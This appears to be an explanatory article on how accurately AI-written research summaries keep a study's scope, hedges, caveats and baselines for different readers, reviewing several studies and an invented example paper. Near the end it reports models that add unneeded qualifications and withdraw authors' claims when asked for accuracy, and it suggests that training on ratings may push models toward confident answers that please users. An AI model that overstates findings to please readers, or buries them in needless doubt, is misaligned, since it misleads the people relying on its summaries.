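# Accuracy in AI-written research summaries for different audiences

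## What a research summary must keep when its readers change

A research summary is a short account of a scientific study for people who have not read the study. A paper's abstract serves specialists. A plain language summary, or lay summary, serves readers without training in the field, such as patients, teachers and officials. A thread is a string of short linked posts on a social network, meant to make people notice a paper. A project page is a website for a single paper, where possible users look for pictures, code and a quick idea of what the work could do for them. Large language models now draft many of these summaries, which people used to write by hand. A summary's *source* is the paper or abstract it is based on, and an *audience version* is a summary of that source for one kind of reader.

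bioRxiv's *Broadening audience, increasing understanding* (2023) describes an early attempt at scale. bioRxiv hosts preprints, biology papers that authors post before a journal publishes them. It began to attach three AI summaries to every preprint: one for readers with little or no scientific training, one for scientists from other fields and one for the authors' fellow experts. By January 2024 it had dropped the middle version, which did not differ enough from the other two, and had let authors edit or delete the text. At Yale School of Medicine, communications staff upload a paper's PDF, a model drafts about 400 words, and one of the paper's authors reviews the draft before it goes online. ICML (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to write their own lay summaries, with at most 200 words on the problem, the solution and the impact. Its guidance compares the result to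 a movie trailer. It has plenty of advice on jargon and storytelling, and none on stating limitations.

### From source to summary

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To get a summary, a user puts an instruction and the source into a single input. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. Those probabilities depend strongly on the source and the instruction, but also on patterns in the other text the model was trained on. No part of this process compares the finished sentence with the paper, so anyone who wants that comparison has to add it as a separate step.

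The instruction to the model can be one line ("explain this to a patient") or most of a page. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) include a long one for lay summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. The model must replace technical terms or define them in brackets, and explain the method with a concrete analogy where that helps. It must also leave hedged statements hedged, keep sample sizes and units, report the caveats stated in the paper, and avoid "breakthrough" unless the word appears in the paper.

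Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, that a tool producing threads or project pages has to "simplify without distorting", stress a paper's contribution without exaggerating it, and keep the limitations in while holding the reader's interest. They regard this, more than writing fluently, as the bottleneck, because practitioners, journalists and users need different details in different words. They are concerned because people often read such texts without the paper. A specialist who doubts an exaggerated claim in an abstract can check the results table, but someone who reads the same claim in a thread may never open the paper and will then know the work only through that claim.

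The three demands conflict, since qualifiers take up space and rarely make a text more exciting. The format probably matters too. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) compared tweets and science news with the papers behind them. Tweets made findings more general, and more sensational, considerably more often than news reports did, but the two differed little in how often they raised certainty or strengthened causal claims.

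### What may change and what has to stay

A writer can change four things to suit the reader: the vocabulary, the emphasis (what comes first, and what gets a sentence rather than a clause), the added explanation, and the amount of detail.

When its readers change, a summary must still give the study's claim, including its direction and size. It must also keep the claim's *scope*, which is the people, conditions, doses, datasets or period to which it applies. Readers also need to know how certain the claim is, which writers mark with *hedges* such as "may" or "suggests". The summary must keep the *caveats*, which are the stated limits on what the study shows, such as a small sample. It must also name the *baseline* used for comparison, such as a placebo, usual care or an earlier method.

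Medicine has a standard checklist for part of what a summary must keep: the population, intervention, comparator and outcome. *FactPICO* (2024), a test set for plain language summaries of randomized trials, checks whether a summary describes these four elements correctly. It separately checks whether the summary reports the result correctly, because a summary can name all four elements and still misstate whether the intervention or the comparator did better.

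Explanation added to a summary needs its own test. *Faithfulness* is whether the source supports a summary's claims about the study. *Factuality* is whether the background added from outside the source is true. A patient may need a correct definition of "placebo" that the source doesn't include, but a check against the source alone would penalize that definition just as it would an invented claim. Liu and colleagues scored human and model summaries of science papers. The human summaries scored below the average of five models when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside evidence counted too. Liu and colleagues explain that people more often add context on purpose, while models more often make it up.

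Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, express the problem in sets. Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the simplified text, and I the facts that matter for this audience and purpose. Then:

- (S ∩ I) − G is lost content, an error;
- G − I is irrelevant new material, also an error;
- (G ∩ I) − S is clarification, which is welcome;
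- (S − I) − G is ordinary summarizing.

The definition depends on I, which changes with the reader. The paper's example is a technical detail that language learners can do without but a non-expert may need to understand the document. People also disagree about I. When five annotators labelled the same 104 instances, their agreement on information and simplification errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. The obvious way to make the definition more stable is to include scope, certainty, caveats and baseline in I for every reader, on the grounds that removing them changes the claim.

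### An invented paper

In this invented example, a paper presents Sift, a new way to train software that answers questions about documents. The score is the percentage of questions the software gets right, averaged over three English datasets. Sift scores 71.2. The baseline, an older training method, scores 62.0 on its default settings ("untuned") and 70.4 after the authors try many settings and keep the best ("tuned"). Sift therefore beats the tuned baseline by 0.8 points and the untuned baseline by 9.2, and tuning accounts for 8.4 of those 9.2 points. The authors trained each system only once. They state as a limitation that the 0.8-point gap could be due to chance, and they conclude that the results "suggest" Sift may improve question answering in English.

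A faithful sentence for each of three audiences might run:

- **Specialists:** "Averaged over three English datasets, Sift scores 71.2 against 70.4 for a tuned baseline (62.0 untuned), but with one training run per system the gap may be noise."
- **Journalists:** "A new way to train question-answering software may be slightly better than a carefully adjusted older one, by less than one percentage point in English-language tests, though the researchers warn that the difference could be chance."
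- **Potential users:** "On three English datasets, tuning the older method lifted it from 62.0 to 70.4 percent, and Sift reached 71.2, a further gain that may be chance because the authors trained each system once."

The journalists' version omits almost every number and explains "tuned". The users' version focuses mostly on the 62.0 figure, since many users will be running the default settings. All three versions keep the language, the tuned rival, the small size of the gain and the doubt about it.

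Even a short summary has room for all this if it makes a small claim. Yale's summaries, for instance, come with a single sentence of about 25 words for the author's profile page. A 20-word sentence would fit there: "In single test runs on English text, a new method answered slightly more questions correctly than a well-tuned older one."

### Ways to spoil it

| Failure | Spoiled sentence |
|---|---|
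| Widened scope | "Sift improves question answering." |
| Lost hedge | "Tests on three English datasets prove that Sift is better than a tuned baseline." |
| Missing caveat | "On three English datasets, Sift scored 71.2 against 70.4 for a tuned baseline." |
| Swapped or missing baseline | "Sift raises accuracy on three English datasets from 62.0 to 71.2 percent", or just "Sift reaches 71.2 percent." |
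| Wrong number | "Sift beats a tuned baseline by 8 points." |
| False added explanation | "The baseline was tuned, which means it had already seen the test questions." |
| Advice the study did not give | "Companies with English-language help desks should switch to Sift." |

The sentence with the widened scope is a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity in it. It is also an *overgeneralization*, a conclusion broader than the one in the source. Earlier work has found models replacing qualified claims with generics when they summarize science. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Laypeople took the generic findings to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A paper's author who is asked to approve a summary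 may therefore miss the widened scope, because the author may read "Sift improves question answering" more narrowly than the public will.

A single paraphrase can remove a hedge. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an empty space behind the breastbone. A small model, Qwen3 8B, rewrote the sentence to say that the disease was the explanation. In the paper's main tests, most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The cause is unknown. Models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or later training may have rewarded decisive answers. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already favour, and found no meaningful link. Random word choice doesn't explain the distortion either, since it grew when the models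 always took the most probable next word.

Caveats are vulnerable partly because of where they appear in a paper. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) used 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and from reports about them. Journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts, but they overstated findings from limitations sections, which a comparison with the abstract alone would miss.

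The baseline problem has also occurred in machine learning research. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a language model's parameters during training, trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning one setting of AdamW, in a recipe that several of those papers had used, could by itself double the training speed of a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested. A thread that repeated "twice as fast" would have matched its source and still passed on a weak comparison. If a summary names the baseline, an informed reader can at least question it.

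Wrong numbers are the simplest failure, but they can be hard to notice. The false 8 in the table is ten times the real gap, yet it looks plausible to anyone who half remembers the 9.2. When Liu and colleagues had five models summarize their own paper, Claude Opus 4.6 reported eight linguistic measures instead of seven, and another model reversed a finding.

The false account of tuning does more damage than a mistyped number, because it makes the rival's results look unfairly obtained and Sift's narrow lead look more impressive than it is. A lay reader who needed tuning explained can't catch the error. The advice to help desks goes beyond the invented paper, which measured accuracy on three datasets and has no data on cost, speed or customers.

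### True sentences that mislead, and too much caution

Two of the spoiled sentences, the one with the missing caveat and the one with the swapped baseline, contain nothing false. A whole paragraph can mislead in the same way: "Sift scored 71.2 percent. The older method scored 62.0. The authors tested both on three English datasets." Every sentence is true, but together they lead the reader to believe in a nine-point advance.

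Research on news calls this "context bias." As defined in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), an article has context bias when it omits facts that a sensible reader needs to judge its main claim fairly, even if every statement in it is accurate. One example is a report that a drug proved effective in clinical trials, which leaves out that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was funded by the manufacturer. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that factual-looking previews misled mainly by leaving out background. Restoring the missing context was often enough to correct them, with little rewriting. For Sift, adding "in a single run" would restore much of the missing context. A checker who only asks whether each sentence in the summary is true won't notice that those words are missing, so the checker also has to go through the source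 and look for what the summary left out.

More hedging is not always safer. A reader learns almost nothing from "Sift might help in some cases, but much more research is needed", because it leaves out what the researchers measured. Participants in the study by Peters and colleagues found bare generics overconfident, but they also disliked "might". One wrote that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Most (64 percent) preferred "this study suggests". Belem and colleagues make the related point that lowered certainty can hide well-supported conclusions.

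Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that understating what AI can do also does harm. A company that can see a language system works for its purposes has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Bowman accepts that hype is real and harmful, and holds that better reporting should reduce both hype and understatement. His main example is a 2017 paper that showed how easily added sentences could fool the question-answering systems of the time. Later papers kept citing it as evidence about current systems, often without naming the ones it had tested. The best of the tested systems scored 39 on one of the paper's two test sets, but by 2019 a newer system scored 69. The citing papers made AI look worse than it was by applying an old result too broadly.

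## Comparing summaries with the papers they describe

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with their source texts and counted how often a summary drew a broader conclusion than its source. Their count covers two of the failures in the table of spoiled sentences, widened scope and advice the study did not give. It excludes wrong numbers and swapped baselines, and a lost caveat counts only if the loss also changes the form of the conclusion.

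### How the comparison worked

The researchers collected 200 abstracts. Half came from four general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*), and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals that publish across fields. They took the 25 latest research abstracts from each journal, counting back from December 2023. They added 100 full articles from the medical journals, all reports of clinical studies. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts, and three of them also wrote 600 summaries of the articles. Four models were already in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025.

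Peters and Chin-Yee used three prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. None of the prompts named a reader or gave the model a role, so the study tested what models write by default. Peters and Chin-Yee note that a model told to write as a press officer or a specialist may broaden claims more or less often.

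Two researchers then checked the conclusions of every text for generics, results in the present tense, and advice. A past-tense result ("the patients improved") covers only the people in the study, while a present-tense one ("patients improve") extends to others like them. Advice goes further, and scientists may have avoided it for lack of evidence. The researchers classed a text as having a broad conclusion if they found even one such claim. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, classed 100 of them again, and Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. That is high for this kind of work, probably because tense and missing quantities are easier to spot than errors of meaning.

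### Results by model

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts. The table shows the percentage of texts with a broad conclusion. A dash means that the researchers did not run that prompt.

| Text | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| *The abstracts themselves* | *20* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
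| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

These are net figures. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, so there were 65 broad summaries compared with 20 broad abstracts. Each of the newer models broadened far more often than it narrowed.

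The three Claude models had the lowest rates of broad conclusions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between any of them and the abstracts, and they suggest using Claude to summarize science. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker than this suggestion implies. It drew broad conclusions in 40 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts did, and ChatGPT-4.5 did so in 41. Yet the paper lists only ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that broadened conclusions significantly. The p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, was 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.064 for Claude 3.7, on either side of the usual cutoff of 0.05. Neither meets the stricter cutoff of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this analysis.

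The paper's other main claim, that newer models did worse, holds within model families. LLaMA's score rose from 51 to 89 and Claude's from 19 to 40, where higher scores are worse. The pattern is less clear across families, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 both did better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 when the prompt was simple.

The field matters more than the paper's summary suggests. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 came from the 100 abstracts in general science journals. The same subtraction for the four older models, which summarized both sets, gives between 83 and 91 broad summaries out of 100 in general science. GPT-4 Turbo added 30 broad conclusions in medicine and 3 in general science. Top medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, and a summary can broaden a conclusion by changing it to the present. This measure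 already counts a present-tense conclusion as broad, so it can't detect further broadening. The invented Sift paper's conclusion is in the present tense, so a summary that cut "in English" would register no change.

### Odds and frequencies

The paper reports most of its comparisons as odds ratios, which readers easily mistake for ratios of frequency. The odds of something are the share of cases where it happens divided by the share where it doesn't. For the medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, with the simple prompt:

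- abstracts: 20% broad, 80% not, so the odds are 20/80 = 0.25;
- summaries: 65% broad, 35% not, so the odds are 65/35 = 1.86;
- odds ratio: 1.86/0.25 = 7.4;
- ratio of frequencies: 65/20 = 3.25.

Both ratios describe the same 45-point difference. The two are close when an event is rare, and they drift apart as it becomes common. For LLaMA 3.3 the paper gives an odds ratio of 39 and words it as 39 times more likely. Read as a frequency, that would mean broad conclusions in 780 percent of summaries. The real frequency was 89 percent with the simple prompt, about four and a half times that of the abstracts. (The paper's own odds ratio for ChatGPT-4o is 9 rather than 7.4, because the researchers' statistical model also takes account of prompts, temperature and the repeated use of each abstract.)

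A reader can turn an odds ratio R back into a frequency only if they know the starting share p. The new share is Rp / (1 − p + Rp), which is 65 percent when R = 7.4 and p = 0.20.

### Models against expert digests

The study's best-known figure comes from comparing 600 model summaries of the 100 full articles with short digests of the same articles, written by experts for clinicians and published in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). How much more common that makes broad conclusions depends on how common they were in the digests. If 20 percent of the digests had one, about 55 percent of the model summaries would. If 40 percent did, about 76 percent of the model summaries would, which is less than twice the digests' rate. The digests did not differ significantly from the articles,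 whereas the model summaries had 6.72 times the articles' odds of a broad conclusion.

The odds ratio of 4.85 is an average over very different models. Converting the paper's regression coefficients gives separate odds ratios relative to the digests: about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API, between 3 and 6.5 for the same model in three runs through ChatGPT, 17 for ChatGPT-4o, and 29 for DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of the 600 summaries, so the average mostly reflects the oldest of the three models. The researchers did not test Claude this way.

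They also warn against treating *Journal Watch* as typical of human writing. Specialists write it for other specialists and have little reason to exaggerate. University press offices or marketing departments might well broaden claims more often. The comparison therefore shows only that careful experts outperformed these models in early 2025.

### Temperature, the accuracy prompt and possible causes

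Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At 0, the model almost always picks the most probable one. In the 400 summaries the researchers produced at temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. They recommend a setting of 0 when the stakes are high, though many chatbot websites don't let users change it. But in the tests by Belem and colleagues, always picking the most probable word made the distortion of certainty worse. The two studies measured different things in different models, so a low temperature might keep summaries from broadening a paper's conclusions and still distort how certain those conclusions are, which makes it unreliable as a general safeguard.

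The accuracy prompt backfired, raising the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95 percent interval 1.11 to 3.26). Most of the increase came from DeepSeek, where broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 percent. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they fell from 31 to 24 percent. The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall, although it raised DeepSeek's rate by 22 percentage points and lowered LLaMA 3.3's by 13.

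Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to "ironic rebound" in psychology, in which people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of it more. Perhaps the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies" similarly make inaccuracy more likely, but the researchers say this remains to be tested. One test would compare that wording with a positive instruction, such as "keep every qualifier", but the study had only one accuracy prompt.

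Length is another possible explanation. Since one broad claim is enough to class a whole summary as broad, longer summaries are more likely to be classed that way. Suppose each claim has a 20 percent chance of being broad, independently of the others. A summary with three claims then has a 49 percent chance of being classed as broad, and one with five has a 67 percent chance. If the accuracy prompt led models to write more, the share of broad summaries would rise even if each claim was no more likely to be broad. The researchers adjusted for temperature, prompt and retesting, but not for length.

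They suggest that the general tendency to broaden claims may come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers. Raters may prefer answers that sound confident and apply widely to ones that are precise but complicated, so the model learns to drop qualifiers. Earlier research had found that such training can make models overconfident and reduce hedging. The further training might also overwrite skills the model had before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Or models may have learned to broaden claims from the writing of scientists, who often generalize beyond their own evidence.

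The study tested none of these. It does note that ChatGPT-4.5, which was available only as a "research preview", broadened less than most of the other new models, and it treats this as consistent with the idea that finished products have had more training towards pleasing users. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, and the label "preview" doesn't show how much of this training the model had received. A proper test would compare the same model before and after training on ratings.

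### What counted as broadening

The paper prints examples that differ a great deal in how much they matter.

| Source | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the herpes virus "was frequent" after a first genital infection | It "is common initially" after a first infection | Tense; the patients and the decline over the first year are still there |
| Each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | A correlation has become a cause |
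| A procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" | It "is a safe and effective treatment option" | A procedure that surgeons can carry out has become one that works |
| The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach | Support has become a recommendation |

The herpes sentence would mislead hardly anyone, but the diabetes sentence would mislead readers because "lowers" implies that a change of habits would bring the benefit. Women who already make healthy choices may differ from others in many other ways. The paper nevertheless classifies both sentences as shifts from past to present tense, and it has no category for a correlation restated as a cause.

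The paper's most serious example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original study concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other treatments, and that it had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. The summary omits the dose, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also adds the word "safe", although the quoted conclusion contains no claim about safety. These changes could affect a doctor's or parent's decision, but the paper's count gives this summary the same weight as the one with "is common".

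The paper's headline percentages mainly measure changes in tense. In its detailed breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became broad equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and every prompt. This follows from the definitions, because a generic is always in the present tense. The most common single change was from a quantified claim to a generic, but it did not affect the overall classification where the source already had a present-tense conclusion. The percentages therefore overstate the harm where only the verb changed, and they miss harm in any summary that lost a dose or a comparison but stayed in the past tense.

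### Is a broader summary a worse one?

The researchers counted departures from the source's wording but did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. A present-tense claim about a well-replicated finding might be broader than the claim in one abstract and still be true. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, nevertheless described the broader conclusions as inaccurate.

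In the newsletter post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch builds a wider criticism on this gap. Grawitch argues that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, so almost any plain-language rewording will look like an error when compared with them. The same scientists interpret and speculate in their discussion sections, often going well beyond anything the coders marked in the AI summaries. Readers expect a summary to do some of that interpreting. The *Journal Watch* digests have a similar problem as a standard of comparison, because they belong to a narrow genre for clinicians. On this view, the study is a sound test of how closely summaries keep to the text but provides much less evidence about whether they mislead.

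Peters and Chin-Yee do not appear to have published a reply, but they anticipated part of the argument in their paper. They grant that generics can be useful and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now, but hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get the source's claim without any change in its scope. Peters similarly told Live Science, for *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalization can seem harmless or even helpful until someone notices that it has changed the meaning of the research.

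Grawitch is right that the percentages don't measure how many summaries are misleading. The argument about abstracts is weaker than it looks, because the researchers also compared summaries of full articles with the articles themselves and found a larger difference. The argument about discussion sections is also limited, because readers of a discussion have the methods and results as well, while someone with only the AI summary of the dulaglutide trial would not know about the 26 weeks. The experiments on generics in the previous section also suggest that lay readers will interpret such a claim more broadly than the researchers would.

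### Compression to one sentence

If summaries broadened findings mainly for lack of space, one-sentence summaries should broaden them most. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 short summaries written by researchers, mostly in biology and medicine, and paired each with the paper's abstract, but they did not measure scope. The summaries came from review articles in which researchers add a sentence to some references to explain what the paper contributed. The abstracts averaged 192 words and the summaries 25, or about an eighth of the length.

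Five open-weight models then summarized the same abstracts, given five examples to imitate and a target length. Only Gemma 3 came near the target, averaging 29 words. Llama 4 averaged 43, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss about 60, and Qwen3 153, partly because some of its outputs ran on far too long. The models also reused more of the abstracts' words. Between 33 and 40 percent of the words in their summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46 percent for the researchers. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, the researchers' summaries were slightly easier to read than the abstracts, while every model's summaries were harder.

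This closeness doesn't mean the summaries are faithful. A sentence can use only words from the abstract and still be too broad, because deleting "in mice" adds no new words. The prompt probably didn't help. It included instructions to be accurate and to cover novel approaches, significant results and "broader implications", but none to keep limits on scope.

The human summaries are an imperfect standard for scope because people also widen claims when they condense a paper. One example in the paper describes a method for locating genes "in farm animals", while the source had applied it to milk production in dairy cattle. The expert who wrote the sentence presumably knew that the method would work in other farm animals, and was writing for other geneticists. Whether such a wider claim misleads depends on the reader. The comparison is also uneven, since the researchers may have read the whole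 paper while the models were given only the abstract.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and no one appears to have repeated their test on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on their paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. But Grawitch used only that one article and calls the test anecdotal. The 2026 study by Peters and colleagues examined how models interpret generics and did not repeat the summary test.

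The nearest evidence on current models comes from longer reports that draw on many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from such reports. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for qualifications and contrary findings. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. The authors regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On questions about AI research, the share of conclusions with such scores was 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

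Overstatement clearly persists, and Claude's advantage did not carry over to this task. The exact rates are less certain, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the claims that the judge scored that high. The agents also overstated claims partly because they hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. This problem doesn't apply to a model that summarizes one paper in full, so these figures can't substitute for a replication.

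Two other studies compare texts more directly. Belem and colleagues gave models single findings from scientific papers to rewrite. Claude 4.5 Haiku changed the certainty of 48 percent of the findings when asked for a plain paraphrase and 75 percent when asked for the style of *The New York Times*. The figures for GPT-5.4 nano were 38 and 44 percent. These figures include both increases and decreases in certainty, though increases were more common for most models. Manual inspection showed that Claude and Gemini used the phrasing of science journalism ("discovered", "scientists have"), while the GPT model mostly kept the paper's verbs. The requested audience, which the 2025 study left out, seems to make a large difference for some models.

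Liu and colleagues tested bigger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five collections of texts, one of them science news. Three people rated each summary without knowing who had written it. They scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness and informativeness, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. The ratings don't separate overly broad claims from other kinds of unfaithfulness.

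The result on accuracy prompts looks the most dated. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of claims with a score of 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Accuracy prompts can even make some recent models too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish the text, the models added no unsupported qualifications beyond the authors' own level. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all added them, and Astra also withdrew some of the authors' claims.

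Two doctoral students checked Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the claims Astra withdrew had been overstated, but most of the qualifications it added were of no use to a careful reader. Revising a paragraph is a different task from summarizing a paper, so this does not overturn the 2025 finding. But it does make it risky to assume that asking for accuracy will still lead to broader claims in a summary, because a current model may instead add so many doubts that the result is hard to find.

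## Expert checks of summaries written for several audiences

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't tell their models who would read the summaries, so their results can't show whether a patient gets a less accurate account of a trial than a doctor does. Testing that requires summarizing the same source for several audiences and checking each version. Williams (2026) did this for clinical trials in *Faithful by Design*, with versions for healthcare providers, patients and payers (the insurers and other bodies that decide which treatments to cover).

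### One trial, three readers

Williams drew 200 completed trials (146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes) from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Each summary was based on a registry record with seven fields, including the number of participants, the main outcomes and the results. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every trial for every audience in 150 to 200 words, for a total of 1,800 summaries. The prompts described the decision the reader had to make and instructed the model to use only the record and to note when data were missing.

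One annotator scored 51 summaries against their records on six dimensions, from 1 (a clear violation) through 2 (a minor problem that would not materially mislead) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest mean score, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy, which covers numbers such as effect sizes and percentages, at 2.29. Selective reporting, or favouring good results over bad, scored 2.71, and handling of statistical claims 2.73. Coverage of the main outcomes and reporting of risks also scored above 2.29.

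If the annotator gave only whole-number scores, a mean of 1.55 means that between 23 and 37 of the 51 summaries (45 to 73 percent) received a 1. The lower figure assumes all the others got a 2, and the higher figure assumes they all got a 3. Each summary that received a 1 contained a clear violation, even though the prompt had forbidden outside information. Some of the unsupported claims may be true. Williams gives the example of a sentence about how a drug works when the record doesn't mention it. The scores don't separate true additions from false ones.

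No audience consistently got more faithful summaries than the others. The patient versions did slightly worse on unsupported claims, which Williams attributes to the extra paraphrase and inference that plain language needs. Both findings are weak because the study had only 51 summaries, about 17 per audience and fewer than six for each combination of model and audience. If scores typically vary by 0.7 points around their mean, two audiences would have to differ by almost half a point on this three-point scale before the gap could be distinguished from chance. The study therefore can't rule out that summaries for patients are modestly less faithful.

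As a remedy, Williams also tested adding ten background abstracts to the prompt for each trial. A search program picked them from 13,746 abstracts that the registry links to trials in these fields. The record was still the only permitted source of claims. The program favoured abstracts connected to the trial by a *knowledge graph*, here a database linking papers to the drugs and diseases they mention. The graph's data ended in December 2020, and an early version of the search found no abstracts for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, two widely used cancer drugs.

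The models then wrote all 1,800 summaries again. A small language model judged whether the record supported each sentence, and the share of sentences that passed rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs to compare, even a change this small is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But no person scored the new summaries, and the automatic scores were not meaningfully correlated with the annotator's marks for unsupported claims (−0.06 for the main score), so the remedy may have done nothing about the most common failure.

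### Four readers and a list of errors

Only someone who knows the field can check background that a summary adds to its source. Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding LLM Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries*, had two computer science undergraduates rate lay summaries of medical abstracts. On one set of abstracts, GPT-4 and Mistral scored 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The researchers note that these scores cover only how accurately the summaries convey the abstract, because non-experts can't reasonably be expected to catch a wrong definition.

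In December 2025 the same group followed this with a collection that physicians had reviewed. It has four versions of each biomedical abstract, for laypeople, pre-medical students, researchers outside medicine and medical experts. Reviewers compared each version with the abstract, highlighted faulty passages, labelled them and suggested corrections where necessary. The labels fall into four groups:

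- **new information:** a wrong definition, wrong background, or a synonym that changes the medical meaning;
- **inference:** a contradiction, an omission, an unsupported generalization or causal claim, a misreading, or a wrong name, number or dose;
- **structure and readability:** poor organization or grammar, or language too technical or too simple for the reader;
- **hallucination:** content that neither the abstract nor general medical knowledge supports.

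Reviewers need medical expertise to check new-information errors, but they can check inference errors against the abstract. This distinction separates factuality from faithfulness, which Williams's six dimensions do not do.

Lay and expert versions are open to different errors. Lay versions average 271 words and expert versions 166, partly because lay versions add definitions and context, and each definition can be wrong. Expert versions have more figures that can be wrong, because the expert prompt asked for all the relevant experimental parameters and numerical results. The two middle versions barely differ in length or difficulty, which was also bioRxiv's reason for dropping its middle summary.

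The group also had four older models write all four versions. When the prompt contained no examples, the expert versions scored highest for every model on an automatic measure of consistency with the abstract. The lay versions came second, ahead of both middle versions, so scores did not fall steadily as the language became simpler. But this measure gives higher scores to copied text. In their earlier study, Salvi and colleagues found that it gave 82 out of 100 to a model that often repeated the abstract and 32 to the model that their human raters considered most accurate.

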